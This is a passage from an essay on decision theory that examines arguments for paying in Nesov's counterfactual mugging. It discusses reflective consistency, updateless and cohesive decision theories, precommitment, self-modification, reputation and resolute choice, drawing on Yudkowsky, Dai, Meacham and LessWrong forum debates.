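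In the third, someone has lost a bet that will never be offered again, as Nesov's agent has. If Samuelson's colleague had accepted the single bet and lost, and could leave the restaurant without paying, the bet's average value of $50 wouldn't make it profitable to hand over the $100 now. He might pay because he had agreed to the bet or because he wanted his colleagues to trust him, but Nesov's agent has neither reason.

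### Pooling a known loss

People can make a risky bet safer by sharing it. Suppose a hundred payers are about to receive Nesov's offer, each with a separate coin toss, and they agree to split their gains and losses equally. A payer alone has an even chance of losing $100, but a member of the pool loses money only if all hundred coins land tails. Each member's expected gain is still $4,950, while the standard deviation falls from $5,050 to $505. Anyone reluctant to accept the offer because of the risk now has much less reason to hesitate.

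Suppose you are a member, your coin has landed tails, and you can still refuse to pay. Paying takes $100 out of the pool and leaves each member $1 worse off. It doesn't increase anyone else's winnings, because the predictor rewards each member according to what that member would do. The pool reduces your share of the loss from $100 to $1, but paying still leaves the members $100 worse off in total than refusing would.

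Peirce's unlimited community doesn't change this. If you care about everyone the predictor makes offers to as much as yourself, you will be glad if they are all payers, since they will be much richer on average. But your own payment still makes the group $100 poorer. Encouraging others to become payers, so that they gain later, might be a good reason to pay, but it depends on later bets, so it doesn't apply to an isolated loss.

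Michael Zhao's more recent long-run argument, in *Ignore Risk; Maximize Expected Moral Value*, looks better suited to the problem. He argues that each choice should be guided by the whole series of choices we would prefer to make. All but the most risk-averse people, he says, would prefer a series in which they always chose the option with the highest expected value. Zhao is writing about moral decisions under uncertainty, but a payer might similarly argue that paying belongs to the best series of choices, even though this payment gains them nothing.

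This argument works only if you compare lifetimes of choices before the toss, when the best one includes paying on tails. Once the coin has landed tails, the same lifetime is better with a refusal in place of the payment.

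## The argument from reflective self-consistency

Once the coin has landed tails, paying the $100 is a loss, even if long runs or other people's bets are taken into account. Someone who pays for the sake of reflective self-consistency can admit this, because their reason concerns the rule they follow. An agent is reflectively self-consistent if, when it examines its own decision rule, it would not prefer a different rule or a different act from the one its rule requires. An agent that likes getting offers such as Nesov's but refuses to pay when it loses seems to fail this test.

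In full, the argument runs:

1. You welcome offers of this kind, meaning that you would rather get them than not.
2. The offers are worth something only to an agent that pays when it loses.
3. You have received such an offer, and you have lost.
4. If you welcome the offers and refuse now, you are following a rule that you would yourself advise against, because by your own estimate another rule does better.
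5. So you should pay.

If the predictor is accurate, it follows arithmetically that the offers are worth something only to agents who pay. Your loss is a fact about the coin. Welcoming the offers is a preference, but hardly an arbitrary one, since anyone who wants money and would pay on tails should welcome them.

The last step of the argument is normative. Before the toss, a rule of paying is worth $4,950 more than a rule of refusing, but the arithmetic doesn't show that this difference counts against refusing once you know the result. To conclude that you should pay, you need a further principle, such as that you should follow the rule you rate highest even when you can see that doing so gains you nothing. Someone can accept every number in the argument and still reject that principle.

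### What it means to welcome an offer

You can measure how much you welcome an offer by the largest fee you would give to receive it. Suppose someone could, for a fee, get the predictor to make you an offer before it tosses the coin. The offer is worth up to $4,950 if you are a payer who values every dollar equally, and nothing if you are a refuser. If you put the chance that you would pay at a, the offer is worth a × $4,950 to you, so someone who is 80% sure they would pay should give up to $3,960 for it.

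Planning to take the reward on heads and refuse to pay on tails doesn't make the offer worth more to you than it is to someone who pays. The plan fails because the predictor foresees the refusal. If it worked, the offer would be worth 0.5 × $10,000 = $5,000. Anyone who plans to refuse and still looks forward to such offers has therefore misunderstood the bet.

These prices apply only while the result is unknown. After tails, the offer is worth −$100 to a payer, who would prefer never to have received it. In Nesov's version, the payer learns of the offer and the result at the same moment, and so never has a chance to welcome that particular offer. A payer can still welcome living in a place where a predictor plays this game, because the average gain is the same whether or not the payer hears of a game before the toss.

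The phrase "an offer of this kind" is less clear than it looks, because the bet you lost fits two descriptions. It is one of all the predictor's bets, which a payer is glad of. It is also one of the bets that you hear about only after the coin has landed tails, and nobody would be glad of those, since each one costs a payer $100. The argument works only with the wider description, and a refuser can fairly ask why you should still use it when you know which way the coin fell.

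### A refuser with no wish for offers

A refuser that knows it is a refuser expects to gain nothing from the predictor's offers and wouldn't spend a cent to get one. When it loses and keeps its $100, it isn't being inconsistent, because it never welcomed the offers. The argument as stated therefore doesn't apply to it.

Even an agent that did welcome the offers has two ways to become consistent. Suppose it valued each offer at $4,950, but then finds itself refusing to pay. It was wrong about itself, and since the predictor foresaw the refusal, the offer was really worth nothing to it. The agent can remove the conflict by paying, or it can keep the $100 and stop looking forward to the offers. Consistency alone is no reason to prefer either, just as you can know that two of your beliefs can't both be true without knowing which to give up.

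A better objection to the settled refuser is that it should want to be a payer when the next offer comes, even though it is indifferent to getting more offers. Suppose it sees a 1% chance of ever meeting such a predictor again. Being a payer at that meeting is worth 0.01 × $4,950 = $49.50 to it now, and being a refuser is worth nothing. If it cares only about money, it should want to be a payer as long as the predictor hasn't yet examined it. Its indifference to the offers comes from its current rule, which it would gladly exchange.

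The refuser can answer by adopting a more careful rule, which is to pay in every future bet but refuse in this one. If the predictor makes a fresh prediction for each bet, that rule is worth exactly $100 more than paying every time, judged by what the agent knows now. An agent with this rule would not want to replace it, so today the agent passes the test. Before this coin landed, the agent would have failed, because making an exception for this bet would have looked $4,950 worse than making none. Payers and refusers disagree about whether the agent should choose by today's judgement or by the one from before the coin landed.

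### Consistency over time

Reflective consistency is broader than the more familiar property of dynamic consistency. LessWrong's *Updateless Decision Theory* defines an agent as dynamically inconsistent if, in some cases, it would strictly prefer to commit early to a different choice from the one it would make at the time.

Yudkowsky describes such an agent in his 2010 paper *Timeless Decision Theory*. At noon someone rolls a hundred-sided die, and the game ends if it shows more than 34. Otherwise, at five past twelve, you get a prize that depends on a switch. If the switch is set to Y, you get $2,400 for certain. If it is set to X, you get $2,500 with probability 33/34 and nothing otherwise.

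Before noon, X offers a 33% chance of $2,500 and Y a 34% chance of $2,400, and many people prefer X. Once they have passed the die roll, many of the same people prefer Y, which now offers a certain $2,400. If the switch starts at Y, such a person will pay a penny before noon to move it to X and another penny after noon to move it back, losing two cents with the switch where it started.

An agent that would commit itself to paying Nesov's predictor, and then refuses on tails, also changes its mind, but it has a better excuse than the gambler with the switch. The gambler learns nothing that bears on the choice, since the setting mattered only if the game continued past noon. The agent in Nesov's bet learns that the coin didn't land heads, the only case in which being a payer makes money. People often change their plans when they learn something new, and we don't usually call them inconsistent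 for it.

But ordinary learning doesn't set an earlier plan against a later choice in this way. Suppose someone means to walk to work but takes the bus because it is raining. They knew it might rain, and if you had asked them the night before what to do in that case, they would have said to take the bus. They still agree with that plan. The agent in Nesov's bet would have said before the toss to pay if the coin landed tails, but it refuses to pay once it learns that the coin did.

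Some defenders of paying rest their case on this pattern alone, without relying on further offers. They argue that when you compare decision procedures, you should count it against a procedure if its user would want one thing ahead of time and another in the moment. The comparison applies even to a bet you will face only once, or never. It gives you a reason to prefer procedures that pay, and so to pay if asked. This claim is weaker than the claim that refusing is a contradiction, since a procedure with one mark against it may still be the best available. Opponents object that a comparison made ahead of time already counts the heads case.

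It also isn't obvious that this demand belongs to decision theory. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as “commitment theory”* treats it as a separate consideration, something like cooperating with your past self. On that view, you could agree that refusing is the better choice for you now and still think you owe your past self the payment. People often keep to earlier plans on such grounds. In Nesov's bet, however, your past self had never heard of the game and made no plan, so you would be cooperating with what your past self would have wanted.

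### From choices to rules

Yudkowsky defines reflective consistency in *Timeless Decision Theory* as a generalisation of dynamic consistency. A decision algorithm is reflectively inconsistent whenever an agent using it wishes it had a different one, even if the agent can't change itself. For example, someone who takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem, but wishes beforehand that they were the sort of person who takes one, is reflectively inconsistent.

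Every dynamically inconsistent agent is reflectively inconsistent, because it wishes its future rule would lead to a different choice. The reverse doesn't hold, since an agent can want a different rule for reasons unrelated to changing its mind. Yudkowsky concedes that he knows no formal way to calculate the expected utility of a whole decision algorithm. He can show that a rule is reflectively inconsistent only by working through a particular problem where the payoffs of different rules are clear.

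Nesov's bet is one such problem, though how an agent judges the rules depends on when it judges them. LessWrong distinguishes three moments, treating the prediction as a copy that the predictor makes of the agent. Before the predictor makes the copy, both a causal and an evidential decision theorist would commit to paying, since committing then would affect the prediction. After the copy exists but before the result is known, the causal theorist would no longer commit, because it can no longer change the copy. The evidential theorist still would, because it regards its own choice as strong evidence of what the copy does. Once they learn that the coin landed tails, both refuse. Both are therefore inconsistent over time on this bet, but the causal theorist changes its mind before it learns how the coin landed.

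### When wanting another rule is no fault

A rational agent can sometimes wish it followed a different decision rule. Yudkowsky imagines a superintelligent being that shows you box A, containing $1,000, and box B, containing $2,000. It will kill your three-year-old daughter unless you decide by picking whichever box comes first in the alphabet. The being monitors your thoughts, so it isn't enough to take box A because you worked out that doing so will save her.

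An agent that maximises expected utility and could rewrite its own rule would add an exception for this one occasion, so its old rule was reflectively inconsistent. Yudkowsky doesn't conclude that the old rule was irrational, because the being punishes a way of thinking regardless of the choice it produces. He counts reflective inconsistency against an agent only on problems where everyone who makes the same decision gets the same payoff, however they arrived at it. He also requires that the agent do systematically worse than others in the long run, and that it can predict this.

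By these standards, Nesov's bet is closer to Newcomb's problem than to the alphabet case. The predictor's decision to award the prize depends only on whether you would pay, not on your reasons. Someone who would hand over $100 out of absent-mindedness gets the same $10,000 on heads as someone who would do so after studying decision theory. Someone who would refuse can expect to do worse over many bets, and can work this out in advance.

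A refuser may still object that it makes no decision on heads, so the predictor withholds $10,000 over something the refuser never does. This is true, but it would be a poor excuse for a refuser who had the same options as everyone else, because it could have had the reward by being ready to pay. It is more awkward for the payer that the refuser is ahead in the bet actually being decided.

Passing the test doesn't prove much by itself either. Yudkowsky describes a causal decision theorist so proud of its reasoning that no sum of money could persuade it to take one box. It is reflectively consistent because it doesn't want another rule, but that is only because it values its current rule so highly. An agent that refuses to pay could be consistent in the same way if no amount of money could outweigh its dislike of paying for nothing. The argument from self-consistency therefore works only against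 agents that judge rules by their payoffs.

### Yudkowsky's claim about the bet

Yudkowsky had applied the idea to this bet a year before that paper, in a forum post also titled *Timeless Decision Theory*. He called paying "the only reflectively consistent answer", arguing that an agent that expects to meet many problems like this one would change itself into one that pays.

Expecting many such bets is an excellent reason to be a payer in future bets, but it doesn't obviously give the agent a reason to pay for the one already lost. If the predictor judges the agent afresh each time, the agent can refuse now and become a payer from the next bet on, without giving up any later reward.

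Yudkowsky's reason works better for an agent that foresaw such problems long ago, because that agent would already have become one that pays. An agent that meets the predictor without warning, as Nesov's does, has had no chance to do so.

In the same post, Yudkowsky admitted he had no general theory that tells the agent to pay. He had a theory, still unpublished, that he believed gave the right answers in Newcomb's problem and some related cases. But here the agent already knows that it won't get the million when the predictor asks for the money. Yudkowsky wanted the agent to decide as if it didn't know how the coin had landed, and then to carry out that decision even though it did know. He had no formal way to say how a choice in one state of knowledge should depend on the choice one would make in another. He thought it was easier to explain informally why you should pay than to produce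 an algorithm that pays.

### Choosing the policy first

A few weeks later, Wei Dai proposed an algorithm in *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009). This was the first version of updateless decision theory. The theory's later form uses policy selection, in which the agent compares whole policies before taking its observations into account and then acts on the best one.

The difference from the usual method is easiest to see in symbols. Let w stand for a way the world might be, P(w) for its probability before the observation, and U for the utility of the result. An agent that updates first observes something, o, and then picks the act a with the highest value of

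Σ P(w | o) × U(w, a),

where P(w | o) is the probability of w given the observation and Σ means that you add up over every w. An agent that selects policies picks the policy π with the highest value of

Σ P(w) × U(w, π),

and then does whatever π prescribes for o.

In Nesov's bet, an agent can adopt a policy of paying on tails or a policy of refusing. Using the probabilities from before the toss, the first policy has an expected value of $4,950 and the second $0. The agent therefore adopts the first, and when it sees tails, it pays without evaluating the policies again.

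Dai expressed the bet as a short computer program. The player starts with $100. If the coin lands tails, the program runs the player's decision rule and takes the $100 if the rule outputs "pay". If it lands heads, the program runs the predictor, which computes what the same rule would output on tails, and adds $10,000 if that output is "pay". Payers and refusers start with the same $100, so paying is still better by $4,950 on average.

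The player's rule appears in both branches of the program, directly in one and inside the predictor in the other, so a single output affects both balances. Dai's agent must also estimate how good the predictor is, and it pays only if its choice affects the prediction enough to cover the $100.

An updateless agent still uses evidence, despite what the name can suggest, as Dai's second example shows. An urn holds five red balls and five white ones. Before each draw, the agent must state the probability that the ball will be red, and it receives a score that rewards accurate probabilities. The best policy is to give the number of red balls left divided by the total number of balls left. The agent starts at 5/10, and if the first ball is red it moves to 4/9, as an agent that updates would.

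The two methods agree there because nothing the agent says after a red ball affects its score in the cases where the first ball was white. Those cases add the same amount to every option, so they don't change how the options compare. The same is true of the heads case in an ordinary bet, but not in Nesov's. An updateless agent departs from ordinary updating only when its choice affects cases that it knows didn't happen.

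### From single outputs to whole policies

Dai's 2009 version considered each observation separately and chose the output with the highest expected utility under the prior, the probabilities held before the observation. It did not yet compare whole policies. This makes no difference in Nesov's bet, where the agent has only one choice to make, but LessWrong gives a case where it does.

Someone tosses a coin, shows you the result, and lets you choose between $10 and $20. You get nothing if your choice differs from the one you would have made had the coin landed the other way. Suppose you think you would have chosen $10 in that case with probability p. If you treat p as fixed, choosing $10 is worth $10 × p and choosing $20 is worth $20 × (1 − p). You will choose $10 whenever p is above two thirds, and an agent that reasons this way however the coin lands can end up with only $10.

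Comparing whole policies avoids this. The four policies are $10 on both sides, $20 on both sides, and two mixed policies that pay nothing. Choosing $20 on both sides is best. Dai noticed the problem himself and corrected the theory in 2010, so the agent now chooses a complete policy and acts on it.

This gives the agent the consistency that a refuser lacks. If it reviews its rule using the same prior and the same values, it finds that it is already following the highest-scoring policy, so it has nothing to gain by changing its rule or committing itself in advance. This guarantee fails in the alphabet case, where an updateless agent would want to change its rule like any other agent, because the payoff depends on how it thinks as well as on what it does.

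The same feature has less attractive results elsewhere. LessWrong gives the example of Alice, who warns Bob that she will hunt him down and beat him up if he steals from her. Suppose a theft costs her $50 and revenge costs her another $100. If Bob would always steal from someone who doesn't retaliate, a policy of never retaliating costs her $50. If he would steal with probability x from someone who does, a policy of retaliating costs her $150x on average, which is less than $50 when x is below one third. In that case, an updateless Alice will take revenge if Bob steals, even though it is too late to prevent the theft and revenge costs her another $100. Anyone who pays Nesov's predictor because paying is part of the best policy has to accept this conclusion too, or find a relevant difference.

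Updateless decision theory supplies the algorithm that Yudkowsky was missing, but showing that an agent can be built to pay doesn't give a refuser a reason to pay. The theory has the agent evaluate policies by its prior probabilities, and the refuser disputes that it should still do so after the coin has landed.

### A counterpart in academic philosophy

A similar theory appeared in academic philosophy at about the same time. In *Binding and Its Consequences*, Meacham (2010) asks when a decision rule recommends itself, a question Brian Skyrms had raised in 1982. Meacham's answer uses comprehensive strategies, which assign an act to every decision problem an agent might face. A rule is self-recommending if the strategies its followers carry out are among those the rule ranks best.

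Meacham doesn't expect any rule to pass this test from every point of view. If you know that a coin landed heads but expect to forget it before you can bet, you may well want your future self to follow a strange rule, such as always betting on heads. The same goes for people who expect their values to change or their willpower to fail. He therefore considers only agents who expect to update in the normal way, keep their values and stick to their rule.

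Evidential decision theory still fails. Meacham considers a version of Newcomb's problem with two transparent boxes, where the predictor puts $1 million in the first box only if it expects you to take that box alone. An evidential theorist sees what is in the boxes and takes both, and so usually gets only $1,000. By the theory's own standard, a rule of taking only the first box, whatever you see, would be better.

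Causal decision theory fails in a case called Satan's Apple. Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces, the first half the apple, the next a quarter, and so on, and offers them to Eve one by one. Each piece is worth its size to her, but if she takes infinitely many, she is expelled from Eden and loses 10 units of utility. Taking any given piece leaves her better off, whatever she does about the others, so she takes them all and ends up with 1 − 10 = −9. Someone who took only the first hundred would have almost the whole apple and stay in Eden. Someone who refuses to pay a lost bet, and is asked again and again, reasons as Eve does, since keeping the $100 is better each time, whatever happens in the other bets.

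Meacham counts such failures as marks against both theories, and offers cohesive decision theory as one that avoids them. It ranks each strategy s by

Σ ic(w : s) × iu(w),

where ic(w : s) is the probability that the agent's initial beliefs give to w on the supposition that it follows s, and iu(w) is the utility it initially gives to w. The agent then does what the best strategy prescribes. It needs no willpower and no earlier promise, and because a strategy can assign different acts to agents with different evidence, what it has learned still affects what it does.

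Meacham doesn't discuss Nesov's bet, but the formula applies to it directly. If the supposition is read evidentially, the strategy of paying still has a value of $4,950, and the agent pays. If it is read causally, the agent pays only if following the strategy could influence the prediction, so the agent refuses if the predictor made its prediction before the agent existed.

The theory closely resembles Dai's, and Meacham had a draft of his paper by 20 May 2009, almost three months before Dai's post. The two probably worked independently.

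Meacham admits that cohesive theories also have odd results. In one example, an alcoholic enjoys the atmosphere of the local bar but believes she will start drinking if she goes. Her best strategy is to go and not drink, so according to the theory she should go, even though she expects to drink. Someone who admires the payer's policy but doubts that they would actually pay is in a similar position. If they are right, the predictor knows it too, and they would get no reward on heads.

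## How the argument differs from precommitment, self-modification and reputation

Someone who thinks paying is the better policy but doubts that they would pay can commit themselves in advance by signing a contract, changing how they make decisions, or making a firm resolution. Someone else might pay to protect their reputation. These can all be good reasons to pay, and they are easy to confuse with the argument from reflective self-consistency because they recommend the same act and often rely on the same expected gain of $4,950. But each depends on something that happened before the loss or will happen after it, and Nesov's version of the bet excludes almost everything like that.

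### Contracts and deposits

A precommitment is a step, taken before you know the outcome, that binds, penalises or settles your later choice. Nesov's example is a contract that penalises you $1,000 if you refuse to pay. If the coin lands tails, paying costs $100 and refusing costs $1,000, so you are $900 better off if you pay. Any penalty above $100 would be enough. The predictor foresees that you will pay, so the contract raises the value of the offer from nothing to $4,950, and you never lose the $1,000.

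Nobody disputes that you should pay if you have signed a contract that penalizes refusal. A causal decision theorist would then pay for the same reason that people pay a small fine to avoid a bigger one. But the contract doesn't show that refusing would be a mistake without the penalty.

topynate (2009), in *Precommitting to paying Omega*, a forum post from the same month as Nesov's, separates devices that remove the option of refusing from devices that only make it worse than paying. If you give a trusted intermediary access to your bank account and tell him to pay the predictor whatever happens, you can no longer refuse. If you leave $1,000 with him and he returns it only if you pay, you can still refuse, but you won't want to.

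The deposit has a cost even if the predictor never appears, because you can't use the money in the meantime. If you could have earned $50 on it in a year, the deposit is worthwhile only if your chance of meeting the predictor that year is above 50/4,950, or about 1%. Instructions to an intermediary cost almost nothing, so they are worth giving even if you are much less likely to meet the predictor. But they are useless if, as topynate supposes, the predictor turns up at your bedside late one night and deals only with you.

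Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne argued in 2004 that a decision rule isn't at fault if it leads agents to disaster only when they can't bind themselves. On that view, a refuser who misses out on $10,000 has no reason to doubt its rule, because it missed out only for lack of a way to bind itself to pay. Meacham argues that this defence has surprising implications for other debates in decision theory and that we should reject it.

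This disagreement matters because, in the argument from reflective self-consistency, the refuser's poor prospects count against its rule. The umbrella defence seems weaker for an ideal agent than for a person. People may fail to bind themselves because they have weak wills or bad memories. An ideal agent always does what its rule requires, so it could bind itself just by having a rule of sticking to the best policy. If it can't count on itself to pay, that is because its rule requires it to reconsider after the toss.

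### Wanting to commit without wanting to pay

The forum contributor MBlume claimed that, for a rational agent, asking what you would do in a situation is the same as asking what you would like to precommit to doing in it. topynate quotes this claim and rejects it. Let p be the chance that the predictor ever appears, and q the chance that your preparations would make you pay. Those preparations are worth q × p × $4,950 to you in advance, so you should want q to be as high as possible. But that value includes the possibility of heads. Once the predictor announces tails, heads is ruled out, and you are choosing only between keeping $100 and giving it up.

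In the post, he acts out the scene. His imagined self makes the predictor prove its powers, checks that his choice will have no other consequences, and then keeps the money, though until he heard the result he had wanted to be someone who pays. He isn't confused. He would have liked to be bound to pay, but he wasn't, so he did what suited him. Similarly, a family might wish that the law made it impossible to pay ransoms, since kidnappers would then leave them alone, and still pay if someone took their child.

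So you can have an excellent reason to precommit to an act but no reason to perform it. MBlume's two questions always have the same answer only if you judge each act by the policy it belongs to, and whether you should do so is the point in dispute.

In the discussion under his post, topynate described one situation where he would hesitate to refuse. Once the coin has landed tails, keeping the $100 just this once seems an obvious improvement on his original strategy. If he expected many more such bets, he would distrust that improvement, because the same reasoning would probably lead him to make the exception again and lose money. But in his version, the predictor convinces him that this is the last problem of its kind he will ever face, so he can't repeat the exception, and he saw no other reason to distrust it. He concluded that he would keep to his strategy only if he valued doing so for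 its own sake, by more than $100.

He thought that anyone who did hand over the money must be unable to refuse, get more out of paying than out of keeping $100, or be irrational. Precommitment devices work by making one of the first two true. Someone who defends paying on grounds of self-consistency has to claim that there is a fourth possibility, in which the payer is free to refuse, gets no satisfaction from paying, and is still rational. He left this possibility out because he assumed that a rational act must be the one with the highest value given what you know when you act.

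The post ends with a precommitment in which its author pledges a beer to every forum member if he ever fails to pay a slightly less awkward version of the predictor. At $5 a beer, refusing would cost him more than the $100 payment if more than 20 members claimed their beer and could hold him to the pledge.

### Changing your own rule

You can also make sure you will pay by changing yourself. For example, topynate considered altering his brain so that paying the predictor would give him a short, intense feeling of reward, worth more to him than the $100, while he went on liking money in every other situation. He didn't know how to do this. He also asked whether he would undo the change on hearing the result, and answered that if undoing it looked better than paying, he must have defined the reward wrongly. An agent altered in this way pays because it now enjoys paying, whereas the payer in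 the argument from self-consistency wants only money, as the refuser does.

A commenter called brianm compared this with nuclear deterrence. A government gains nothing by retaliating after an attack, but it gains a great deal beforehand if its enemy is sure it would retaliate. So, on his account, it appoints officers who will fire, tests them with simulated attacks, and removes any who hold back. The post's author agreed that this is self-modification by an institution. It works only if the officers are in place before the attack, just as an agent has to change itself before it loses the bet.

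An agent that expects such bets has a strong incentive to make this kind of change. According to LessWrong, AI systems whose choices are inconsistent over time have the same incentive, though self-modification is itself risky. Yudkowsky relied on the incentive when he argued that an agent expecting many problems like Nesov's would turn itself into one that pays. How far this supports paying now depends on what the agent would put in its new rule.

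Suppose an agent rewrites its decision rule on Monday. A causal decision theorist will adopt a rule of paying only if the predictor examined it after the change. An evidential decision theorist will adopt a rule of paying in every bet whose result it didn't know when it made the change. Neither rule requires the agent to pay for a bet it already knew it had lost. If the predictor arrives on Monday morning with news of tails, both agents can keep the $100 and adopt their new rules that afternoon.

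Yudkowsky's claim shows that refusers would want to be payers in future bets. To conclude that they should pay now, you also need the premise that a good decision rule wouldn't contain a cutoff date like this. Someone who finds the date arbitrary will see it as a sign that the old rule was always wrong. A refuser can reply that the date isn't arbitrary, because it separates bets the change can still improve from bets it can't.

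The argument from self-consistency requires no earlier step such as precommitment or self-modification, because an agent that already has the right rule doesn't need to change itself. One of topynate's commenters said he would never want to modify himself to make different decisions, and added, "I would, rather, just make the decision itself." A reply in *Counterfactual Mugging* similarly suggests that instead of collecting precommitments, you can work out each decision on the spot in a reflectively consistent way.

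### When no earlier self would have changed

In April 2010, another contributor to the forum argued that self-modification is the correct justification for updateless decision theory. On this view, you should pay because, if you had seen the bet coming, you would have rewritten yourself to pay. But suppose the predictor tossed its coin a million years ago, and would have turned the sky green if the coin had landed the other way. You have seen a blue sky all your life, so you have always had evidence of how the coin fell. You could never have expected to gain by becoming someone who pays in this bet, so if self-modification is the only justification, you have no reason to pay.

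Nesov's coin is more recent, and an agent that had heard of the bet the day before would have wanted to become a payer. According to the discussion of the 2010 post, if the agent hadn't heard of the bet, and so never changed, paying is not ideal given what it knows today, but acting inconsistently over time is bad. The best of the bad options, on this view, is to decide by what the agent knew yesterday, but not by what some other version of it would have known a million years ago.

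This answer treats inconsistency as a drawback to be weighed against the money lost by paying. It may be worth $100 to act as yesterday's self would have wanted, but it is less clearly worth $100,000. The answer also treats an unmodified agent much like one that modified itself. But the modified agent pays because of a change it made, while the unmodified agent knows only that it would have made that change if it had been warned, and it still needs a reason to pay on that basis.

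### Keeping the money and paying from then on

A refuser can accept the arguments for being a payer and still keep the $100. One participant in the forum discussions argued that the bet contains two problems. Before you learn the result, you do best to make yourself trustworthy. Once you learn that you have lost, you do best to keep the money and make yourself trustworthy afterwards, provided you expect to gain enough from similar encounters to make the change worthwhile.

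He restated the problems as two small programming tasks. In both, you submit a program that prints either 0 or 1, and nothing happens if it prints 0. In the first task, printing 1 loses you $100. In the second, it wins you $10,000 or loses you $100 with equal probability. The right answer is 0 in the first task and 1 in the second, and he saw no reason to expect one program to be best for both.

Nesov replied that people can't rewrite themselves at will, and that his version of the bet rules out later encounters. He also argued more generally that any rule you could adopt after hearing the result is one you could have adopted before it, by adding a condition such as "if the coin lands tails, keep the money, then become a payer". When you hear the result and act on it, you are carrying out a conditional rule you already had, even if you had never thought about it.

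That costs the agent money on average if the predictor makes a series of offers. Suppose the agent will refuse to pay the first time it loses and pay every time after that, and the offers continue at least until its first loss. Until then, the predictor foresees at each offer that the agent would refuse after tails, so it gives no reward for heads. A fair coin lands heads once, on average, before it first lands tails. The agent therefore misses $10,000 on average and saves $100, so it expects to end up $9,900 worse off than an agent that always pays.

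But that cost is calculated before the first toss. By the time the agent uses its excuse, the coin has landed tails, and any rewards it missed are already gone. Making the exception at that point still saves it $100 if the predictor judges each new offer afresh. Nesov's answer therefore shows that it is costly to be the kind of agent that makes this exception, but not that such an agent loses anything by making it now. And if no other offer will come, the agent has no reason to become a payer afterwards and can just keep the money.

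### Paying to keep a good name

A reader of *Counterfactual Mugging* suggested a more familiar case. A sweepstakes company is selling $100 tickets for a $10,000 prize, and it comes to your house when only two tickets are left, one of them the winner. You are out, so your neighbour Bob buys one for you. The ticket has an expected value of $5,000 when he buys it, but it loses, and he would like his $100 back.

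Most people who replied thought you should pay Bob, but one pointed out that you have a long-term relationship with him, so the $100 is an investment, and you want him to do the same for you next time. Another wasn't sure that the two outcomes were linked as they are in Nesov's bet. If Bob had picked the winning ticket, he might have given you the prize even if he thought you wouldn't have repaid him for a losing one.

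Suppose Bob is moving abroad tomorrow and nobody will ever hear whether you repaid him. Many people would still think you should, but Bob has a claim on you that the predictor doesn't have, because he spent his own $100 on your behalf. The predictor has spent nothing, so if you refuse to pay it, you leave no debt unpaid.

Reputation is a reason to pay when future offers depend on what you do today. If refusing would forfeit later rewards, a chance of another offer slightly above 2% is enough to make paying worthwhile at Nesov's stakes. But a predictor that examines you afresh each time doesn't need to know how you behaved before. Someone who pays only to impress an audience would also get no reward for heads in a private bet, because the predictor would know that they would have kept the money on tails.

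### A standing rule

MBlume also proposed a rule that you do whatever your past self would have precommitted to, given full knowledge of the situation and your present preferences. Unlike a contract, which covers one bet you know about, this rule covers any number of bets you have never heard of, and it is free to adopt. But nothing enforces it, so you need a reason to follow it when it requires you to hand over $100 for no return.

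brianm, who quoted the rule approvingly under topynate's post, thought he could supply one. If you care enough about keeping your word to yourself, breaking it will feel worse than losing $100. He believed that he had already made himself into someone who would pay, just by thinking the problem through. He expected this to work for $100 but suspected that he would wriggle out of it at higher stakes.

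The thread on Nesov's bet had already raised the drawbacks of taking on a value that makes you feel better for paying. In one comment, the predictor would have revealed how to build a friendly artificial intelligence if the coin had landed differently, and now it asks you to murder 15 people. topynate did not want to become someone who would feel better for having done that. He decided he had been wrong to assume that taking on such a value has no drawbacks.

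A rule that you keep for the sake of integrity holds only up to a certain sum. If all of Nesov's sums were multiplied by 100, you would be asked to pay $10,000 on tails and could receive $1 million on heads. The policy of paying would be as good as before relative to the stakes, and your past self would have been just as keen to precommit to it. But if a clear conscience were worth only $500 to you, you would refuse to pay. The predictor would foresee this, so you would get nothing on heads.

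In a reply to topynate, Nesov admitted that he wasn't sure of the right answer to his own problem. He doubted that a past self has much authority, asking "who is your past self to literally dictate your actions?" He thought that if that self didn't precommit, you are free to do as you like. You wouldn't start following the preferences of an ancestor from 50,000 generations ago just because your existence and morality come from their decisions. But he also observed that when you choose whether to pay, you settle what sort of person you are and how you make decisions, which goes deeper than a disagreement about one act.

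### The standing rule as "commitment theory"

*Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as “commitment theory”* contains a more recent version of the standing rule. It urges readers to make a "great commitment" as soon as possible, before it matters. The commitment is to do, from then on, whatever it would have been good to have precommitted to. The essay claims that this commitment is beneficial by definition.

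Its hardest example adapts a case by the philosopher Will MacAskill. You must take one of two transparent boxes. The right-hand box will cover your living room in glitter, which takes hours to clean up. A long-dead predictor put a bomb in the left-hand box if it expected you to choose the right-hand one, and otherwise left the left-hand box empty. The predictor's error rate was one in a trillion trillion. You can see that there is a bomb in the left-hand box.

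If you had committed in advance to taking the left-hand box, you would almost certainly have found it empty and avoided the cleaning, at a tiny risk of burning to death. Someone who thought that risk worth taking, and who keeps the great commitment, therefore takes the box with the bomb in it and dies. The essay accepts this but doesn't call the choice rational. It suggests that decision theory should be about which choices are rational, and commitment theory about how to make our future selves choose irrationally when that helps.

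A defender of reflective self-consistency makes the bolder claim that paying is the right choice when the time comes. The essay's more modest position is easier to accept, but it gives less help to someone who never made the commitment. They could commit now, with tails showing, and benefit in future bets, but including the bet they have just lost would cost them another $100 and gain them nothing.

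It also isn't always clear what the commitment requires. One reader wondered whether he had committed himself to asking for $9 in every $10 ultimatum game, where one person proposes how to split $10 and both get nothing if the other rejects the split. If the other person has committed to rejecting anything below $9, neither gets anything. Which commitment would have been good depends on what other people have committed to, so the benefit of committing isn't quite true by definition. This problem doesn't arise in Nesov's bet, because the predictor sets fixed terms and there is nobody to bargain with.

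### Sticking to a plan

In 1990 the philosopher Edward McClennen defended another way of keeping to a policy, which he called resolute choice. He held that an agent who has adopted a good plan can rationally carry it out, even when a different act would look better considered by itself. If a resolute agent hears of Nesov's bet the day before and decides to pay on tails, it pays because that was its plan, and it needs no contract or penalty to make it do so.

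Resoluteness helps an agent that knows about the game in advance but cannot bind itself to pay. A causal decision theorist with the same knowledge can foresee that it will refuse to pay, so knowing in advance doesn't help it. But a resolute agent must have already adopted a plan. In Nesov's version, you learn about the game and the result at the same time, so you have no earlier plan to stick to.

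David Gauthier held a similar view. In the 1980s he argued that if it is rational to form an intention, it is rational to act on it, even if the intention was to carry out a threat that has since failed to deter anyone. By 1994 he had narrowed this, arguing that it is rational to carry out a plan only if you can still expect to do better by it than you would have done without it.

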